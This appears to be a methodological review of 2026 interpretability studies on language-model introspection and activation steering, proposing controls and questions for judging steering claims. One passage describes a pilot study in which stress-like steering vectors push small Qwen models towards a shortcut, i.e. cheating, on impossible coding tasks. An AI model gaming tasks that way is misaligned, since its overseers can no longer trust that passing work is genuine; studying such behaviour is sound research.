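Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, added the option of answering "none". They injected a concept at one of ten tokens in three small models, and scored only the first token of the answer so that the model couldn't learn anything from its own words. Averaged over six ways of labelling the positions, the models found the right position in 44% to 66% of trials with an injection and correctly answered "none" in 63% to 89% of trials without one. But when the labels were digits in shuffled order, Llama correctly answered "none" in only 13% of trials without an injection. The researchers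 had also kept only the concepts that worked best in earlier trials, so results for an average concept would be worse.

The models scored below chance when they were injected with random vectors of the same length. Accuracy was also low when the concept's word appeared in the text with no injection, so an odd word alone was not enough for the models to do well.

Zou and colleagues traced the answers to two groups of attention heads. Gate heads influence whether the model reports a position, and one or two router heads influence which position it reports. When the researchers combined the gate heads' output from an injection at one position with the router heads' output from an injection at another, the model usually reported the second position. Restoring the gate heads' normal output suppressed the report even when the router heads still carried the location.

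Macar and colleagues, by contrast, found no single attention head that mattered for detection, perhaps because the tasks differed. An injection at one early token can affect the answer only if attention carries the information forward, whereas an injection that continues to the end of the prompt is already present where the answer begins.

### Detecting an injection or detecting anything odd

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, object that a model could pass Lindsey's test just by noticing that its state is unusual, because its state is unusual on exactly the trials where someone changed its activations. They added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept but nobody changed its activations.

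Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B had both passed the original test, but they often labelled these trials as injections too. That was fairly reasonable with only two options, since the prompt had in a sense injected the concept. The models failed more seriously when Singh and colleagues added a third option, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama performed near chance and mostly chose "injection", while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

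They also argue that even a perfect score would not be enough to show introspection. A simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever an activation's norm passed a threshold. Its reports would be accurate and would depend on its internal state, but it would not represent that state as its own. Zou and colleagues reply that noticing an internal change counts as introspection if the report meets Lindsey's criteria. Part of this dispute is about what "introspection" means, which no experiment will settle.

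Training can make a model nearly perfect at detecting an injected concept while leaving it rarely able to name the concept. Thompson and colleagues trained the same Gemma model to answer whether they had injected a concept, using weak injections that ended before the reply. On concepts not used in training, the model answered correctly every time, with or without an injection. But it named the injected concept only 2.6% of the time, compared with 0% before training. A version also trained to name concepts did so 84.6% of the time, so the information needed to name them was available.

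Neither version became significantly better at "thinking about" a concept on request while copying out a sentence. In small informal tests, they also seemed no better at describing an injected concept without naming it, for example by giving its opposite. The detection training may have taught the model to recognise a signature that injections leave, much as the norm threshold does. This limits what a high detection score can show, but a skill added by training is weak evidence about how an untrained model detects injections.

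### An experiment that could separate the explanations

The studies differ in models, prompts, layers and strengths, so their disagreement about "yes" answers could come from any of these. It would help to test several models with prompts of equal length, stop the steering before the reply, and record log odds as well as answers. The three main explanations predict different changes in the odds of "yes":

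| Explanation | Injection, question about hands | Injection, question about injections | Odd prompt only, question about injections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaning towards "yes" | Rise | Rise | No change |
| Detecting anything odd | No change | Rise | Rise |
| Detecting changed activations | No change | Rise | No change |

A mixture of these patterns is quite possible, and then the sizes of the changes would matter. The last pattern would still not show whether the model represents its own state or has only learned what an injection does to its activations. To find out, researchers would have to identify the mechanism and show that they can disable it without harming the model's ordinary use of the concept.

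### Which part of a report to believe

A steered self-report usually makes several claims at once, and each needs its own control:

| Claim in the report | Control that supports it | What else could produce the claim |
|---|---|---|
| "I notice something" | Unsteered runs, plus false claims in the same format, compared in log odds | A leaning towards "yes" |
| "It is in the sixth sentence" | Injections at every position, shuffled labels and a "none" option | A preference for a position or label |
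| "This one is stronger" | The same pair with the strengths swapped | A preference for the first or second sentence |
| "It came from outside the text" | A prompt that pushes the same concept in words, with its own answer option | Noticing that anything is odd |
| "It is about bread" | Steering that stops before the reply, and a count of how often the model says "bread" after other injections | The vector pushing out the word, or a default guess |
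| "It feels unpleasant" | None, because nobody knows which activations would make it true | Descriptions learned from human writing |

Suppose Claude says that it detects a thought about bread and that the thought feels intrusive. Lindsey's experiment supports the claim of detection fairly well, though his check for a bias towards "yes" compared answers rather than log odds. It gives less support for the claim that the thought is about bread, because he was still steering Claude when it wrote the word. It gives no support for "intrusive", and Lindsey warns that such details may be embellishments.

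## Assessing one published steering result step by step

In *Divergent Response Modes in Frontier Language Models Under Steering Pressure*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) compared how chat models from six developers handle awkward requests, then steered one of them, Llama-3.3-70B. The steering experiment used held-out prompts, an unsteered control and a range of steering strengths. Most of the remaining doubts are about what the result means.

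### What the experiment did

Some of the requests leave out almost everything a writer would need to know. One is just "Comfort a friend whose father just passed away." Llama usually wrote something straight away, but on 42 of 100 such prompts it "derailed", as the paper calls it, mostly by asking the user for details. Claude Opus 4.7 derailed on 60, and the other four models on 5 at most.

To build the vector, Jalal-Kamali fed each prompt and Llama's response back through the model and recorded the activation at the last token of the response. Using half of the prompts, Jalal-Kamali subtracted the average activation for all other responses from the average for derails, scaled the result to a length of 1, and added it at layer 40 of 80, at every token position, while Llama responded to the other 50 prompts. The program always picked the most probable token, so only the vector differed between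 runs. The same panel of six models that had judged the original responses sorted the new ones.

The vector has a length of 1, so the strengths below are directly comparable with the median activation norm at layer 40, which was 12.1.

| Strength | Derails | Rate | Responses cut off at 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| −12 | 0 of 48 | 0% | 28 of 50 |
| −6 | 2 of 48 | 4% | 16 of 50 |
| −3 | 8 of 50 | 16% | 13 of 50 |
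| 0 | 19 of 48 | 40% | 11 of 50 |
| +3 | 24 of 48 | 50% | 7 of 50 |
| +6 | 30 of 48 | 62% | 3 of 50 |
| +12 | 42 of 49 | 86% | 0 of 50 |

The abstract describes this as driving the behaviour from 0% to 86%, which are the rates at the two extremes of the sweep. The unsteered rate was 40%, so the vector lowered it by up to 40 points or raised it by up to 46. A revised version from August 2026, *From Behavior to Mechanism*, gives 60% at +6 and adds an ablation.

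### Did the push change the behaviour?

The vector clearly had an effect. If it had none, a gap as large as 0 of 48 versus 19 of 48 would arise less than once in a million tries, and the rate rises at every step. Only the result at +3 could easily be chance. The unsteered rate is within two points of the original 42%, so running the model on different equipment made little difference.

The judges' instructions apply the label "derail" to both clarifying questions and off-task responses, so a model damaged by steering could count as a success. Jalal-Kamali reports that the text stayed fluent and that the derails at +12 contained several questions, which makes damage unlikely. Relabeling the existing responses, with separate categories for questions and off-task text, would settle the question without new runs.

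The totals also don't show what happened to each prompt. A rise from 19 derails to 24 could mean that five prompts changed, or that twelve started to derail and seven stopped. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) reports that vectors of this kind pushed 30–50% of inputs the wrong way in 2024 work by Tan and colleagues. A list of verdicts by prompt would show whether any prompts moved the wrong way here, and the data for it already exist.

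### Was it this direction in particular?

The sweep includes no other vector, so it can't show whether other vectors would have the same effect. Positive and negative pushes had opposite effects, which is some evidence against general damage, but many vectors that slightly affect an outcome will raise it with one sign and lower it with the other. The small p-values don't help either, because they compare steering with no steering. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) describes an intervention on Qwen3-8B that had a statistically clear effect but failed its test against controls by one to two orders of magnitude.

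The most obvious rival explanation is that the vector makes short replies more likely, and Llama asks clarifying questions because they are short. The number of responses that hit the 500-token limit fell from 28 to 0 across the sweep. Jalal-Kamali treats this drop as a natural result of asking more questions, but concedes that the vector may also encode length.

A test that needs little compute would use only the prompts that Llama answered. The researcher subtracts the average activation for long answers from the average for short ones, scales the difference to a norm of 12, and runs the 50 held-out prompts once with this vector added. If the derail rate rises close to 86%, the original vector may mainly be a vector for brevity.

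For a fuller set of controls, Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, is a good model. Raj steered four models on seven behaviours and compared 109 settings with three kinds of control:

- random vectors of equal norm;
- vectors built from the same examples with the labels shuffled;
- random vectors scaled to disturb the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the real vector did.

The real vectors moved the probability of the intended answer by 12.4 percentage points on average, while all three controls had effects near zero. Shuffling the labels would be the best control for the Llama experiment, because it keeps everything except the link between a prompt and its outcome. Testing twenty shuffled vectors at +12 would require 1,000 short responses.

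The abstract also treats two different directions as one. It reports that a probe detected derailing with an accuracy of 0.87 and that injecting "that direction" changed the behaviour, but the injected vector was a difference of averages, not the direction the probe learned. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* found that the best direction for detecting a concept differed from the best one for steering in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. The cosine between the two directions in Llama would show how far the 0.87 applies to the vector Jalal-Kamali used.

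### Does layer 40 do the work?

Jalal-Kamali doesn't claim that it does, and the experiment gives no reason to think so. The experiment steered only layer 40. The probe worked about equally well from layer 36 to layer 76, and half of the network came after layer 40 and could respond to the steering.

The choice of token is a bigger problem. Jalal-Kamali tests whether the model's internal state reveals its choice before it commits to a response, but takes the activations from the end of the response, when Llama has already asked its question or written its letter. The probe may therefore only be detecting what Llama wrote. As a control, Jalal-Kamali trained the same kind of probe on a one-billion-parameter Llama model that hadn't produced the responses, and it reached 0.72. The large model's higher score of 0.87 could mean that its activations contain extra information about its own choice,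 or only that a small model understands text less well.

Rebuilding the probe and the vector from the last token of the prompt would take one pass through the model for each of the 100 prompts. If the probe still works there, something that predicts the choice is present before the reply begins. The vector might improve too, since Ye and colleagues steered much better with vectors built from the end of a prompt than with vectors built from finished answers.

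The researcher could then try to find where the information arrives by patching between a vague prompt and a detailed one, such as a request to comfort a colleague called Sam in a two-line text message. A dozen prompt pairs would be enough for a first look.

### Does Llama normally use this direction?

The ablation in the revised version is the best evidence that the direction contributes to derails. Removing the direction cut derails from 21 to 9 out of 50 in one comparison and from 23 to 5 out of 50 in the other. Something else must account for the derails that remained.

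How much this ablation adds to the sweep depends on where activations normally lie along the vector. If they lie around +4, setting them to zero pushes them by about −4 on every prompt, and a push of −3 had already lowered the rate to 16% in the sweep. Setting them to their average position instead would avoid this.

The ablation had a random direction as a control, but this is a weak control. An activation at layer 40 has 8,192 numbers, and its component along a random direction is typically only about 1% of its length (1/√8192), so removing that component would change almost nothing. A fair control has to move the activation as far as the real ablation does.

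A push of 12 is about as long as a typical activation, but the paper also doesn't give the natural scale for comparison, which is the distance between the two averages (the vector's length before scaling). Jalal-Kamali could add this number without running the model again. Showing how well the examples agree would also help, because scaling the vector to length 1 hides an unusually short average. Braun traced such short averages to differences that cancel out.

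*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) argues, partly from mathematical proofs, that ordinary text could almost never produce a steered activation. Requiring that it could would therefore be too strict. It is more useful to ask how far the steered activation lies from those that ordinary text can produce.

### Is there an account to check?

Nobody prompted Llama to explain its responses, so the fifth claim doesn't arise directly. But a clarifying question implies that the model lacks some information. The researcher could test this by rewriting the 50 prompts to include the details that Llama's questions were about, then steering at +12 again. If Llama still produces a question about the friend's name when the prompt gives it, the vector produces the form of a clarifying question whether or not anything is missing. If the questions stop, or move on to details that are absent,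 steering has probably changed how much information the prompt must contain before Llama starts writing.

The evidence supports at most the claim that adding this vector at layer 40 makes Llama-3.3-70B derail more or less often on vague requests like these, depending on the sign, and that removing the vector's direction makes the model derail less often.

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) call this kind of result a control handle, as opposed to proof that the model represents the concept. They examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that readers could take about half of them as stronger than the evidence. Jalal-Kamali's discussion mostly avoids this problem by describing the result as an existence proof that the behaviour can be steered, but the revised title does not, because it promises a mechanism.

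### A pilot with four prompts

Usman (2026), in *Under Pressure*, tested whether stressful feedback makes small models cheat on impossible coding tasks. The vector was the average activation after feedback labelled "pressure" minus the average after calm feedback, scaled to a length of 1. Usman added it at strengths of +4 and −4 while two Qwen models chose between options A and B on four prompts. The figures are the average probability of B, which was always the shortcut:

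| Model | No steering | Towards pressure | Towards calm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 51.8% | 58.7% | 44.8% |
| 0.8 billion parameters | 15.8% | 11.8% | 27.2% |

The vector almost certainly changed these probabilities, since the experiment involved no random sampling. It is almost entirely unknown whether the same would happen on other prompts. Even if the probabilities had moved in the same direction on all four prompts, chance alone would produce such agreement one time in eight. The 0.8B model moved in the wrong direction, and its largest shift (11.4 points) was bigger than either shift in the 2B model. That result has to count against the label if the 2B result is treated as support for it.

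The reading stops at the second claim because Usman tested no other vectors and never swapped the letters, so the vector may just favour one letter. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) show in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* that this can happen. They built vectors for judging whether an act was taboo, normal or expected, with a letter for each answer, then reassigned the letters. In one rearrangement, steering raised the old letter's score by 3.00 relative to its rival but lowered the score of the right meaning by 0.33. The old letter had the larger effect in all five rearrangements, although the meaning had the larger effect on another dataset.

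Unlike those vectors, Usman's did not come from prompts that contained the letters. But Usman steered at the last of 24 layers, so no later layer can process the change. It goes almost directly into the scores for the next token, and should therefore favour the same letter by roughly the same amount whichever option is the shortcut. Swapping the letters on four prompts would test this with very little computing, and the effect would probably stay with the letter.

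The label "pressure" is also doubtful. The pressure feedback included permission to take a narrow shortcut, while the calm feedback included a request for the most truthful answer. Shortcut language appeared in 11 of 20 responses to the pressure feedback, compared with 2 of 20 responses to feedback that included a threat to cancel the project. The vector may therefore represent permission more than stress.

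Usman reports the natural difference that Jalal-Kamali left out. It was 18.15 in the larger model and 34.24 in the smaller one, so the push was 22% of the difference in the larger model and 12% in the smaller. In the smaller model the difference was below 2.5 at every earlier layer. The software may have rescaled the last layer's activations before recording them, which is worth checking. The pilot included no ablation or tracing, so it provides no evidence on the later claims. Usman calls the result suggestive, which is about right for the 2B model alone.

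Even a larger, better-controlled two-option test might not predict what a model writes freely. When Raj moved from fixed choices to open-ended answers, steering still increased or decreased flattery as intended. But steering towards refusal did not increase refusals, and steering in either direction along the hallucination vector slightly increased hallucination.

### Questions to put to a steering paper

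1. What was the unsteered rate, and does the headline figure start from it?
2. Did the researchers choose the layer and strength on different prompts from the ones they report?
3. Could a broken or off-topic answer count as a success?
4. How many individual prompts moved the wrong way?
5. What did unrelated and label-shuffled vectors of equal norm do?
6. Do the activations behind the vector come from before the behaviour or after it?
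7. How long is the push compared with the natural change at the same site?
8. Does the effect follow the meaning when the answer labels swap, and does it appear in free text?
9. If the paper names a place, did anyone patch or block it?
10. Does an ablation weaken the unsteered behaviour more than a control that moves the activation equally far?
11. Does the steered model adapt when the usual response no longer serves the supposed aim?
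12. If the model explains itself, does the explanation change when the researchers change the cause?
13. What else got worse? Raj chose strengths meant to cost no more than three points on three standard tests, and maths scores still fell by about ten points on average.
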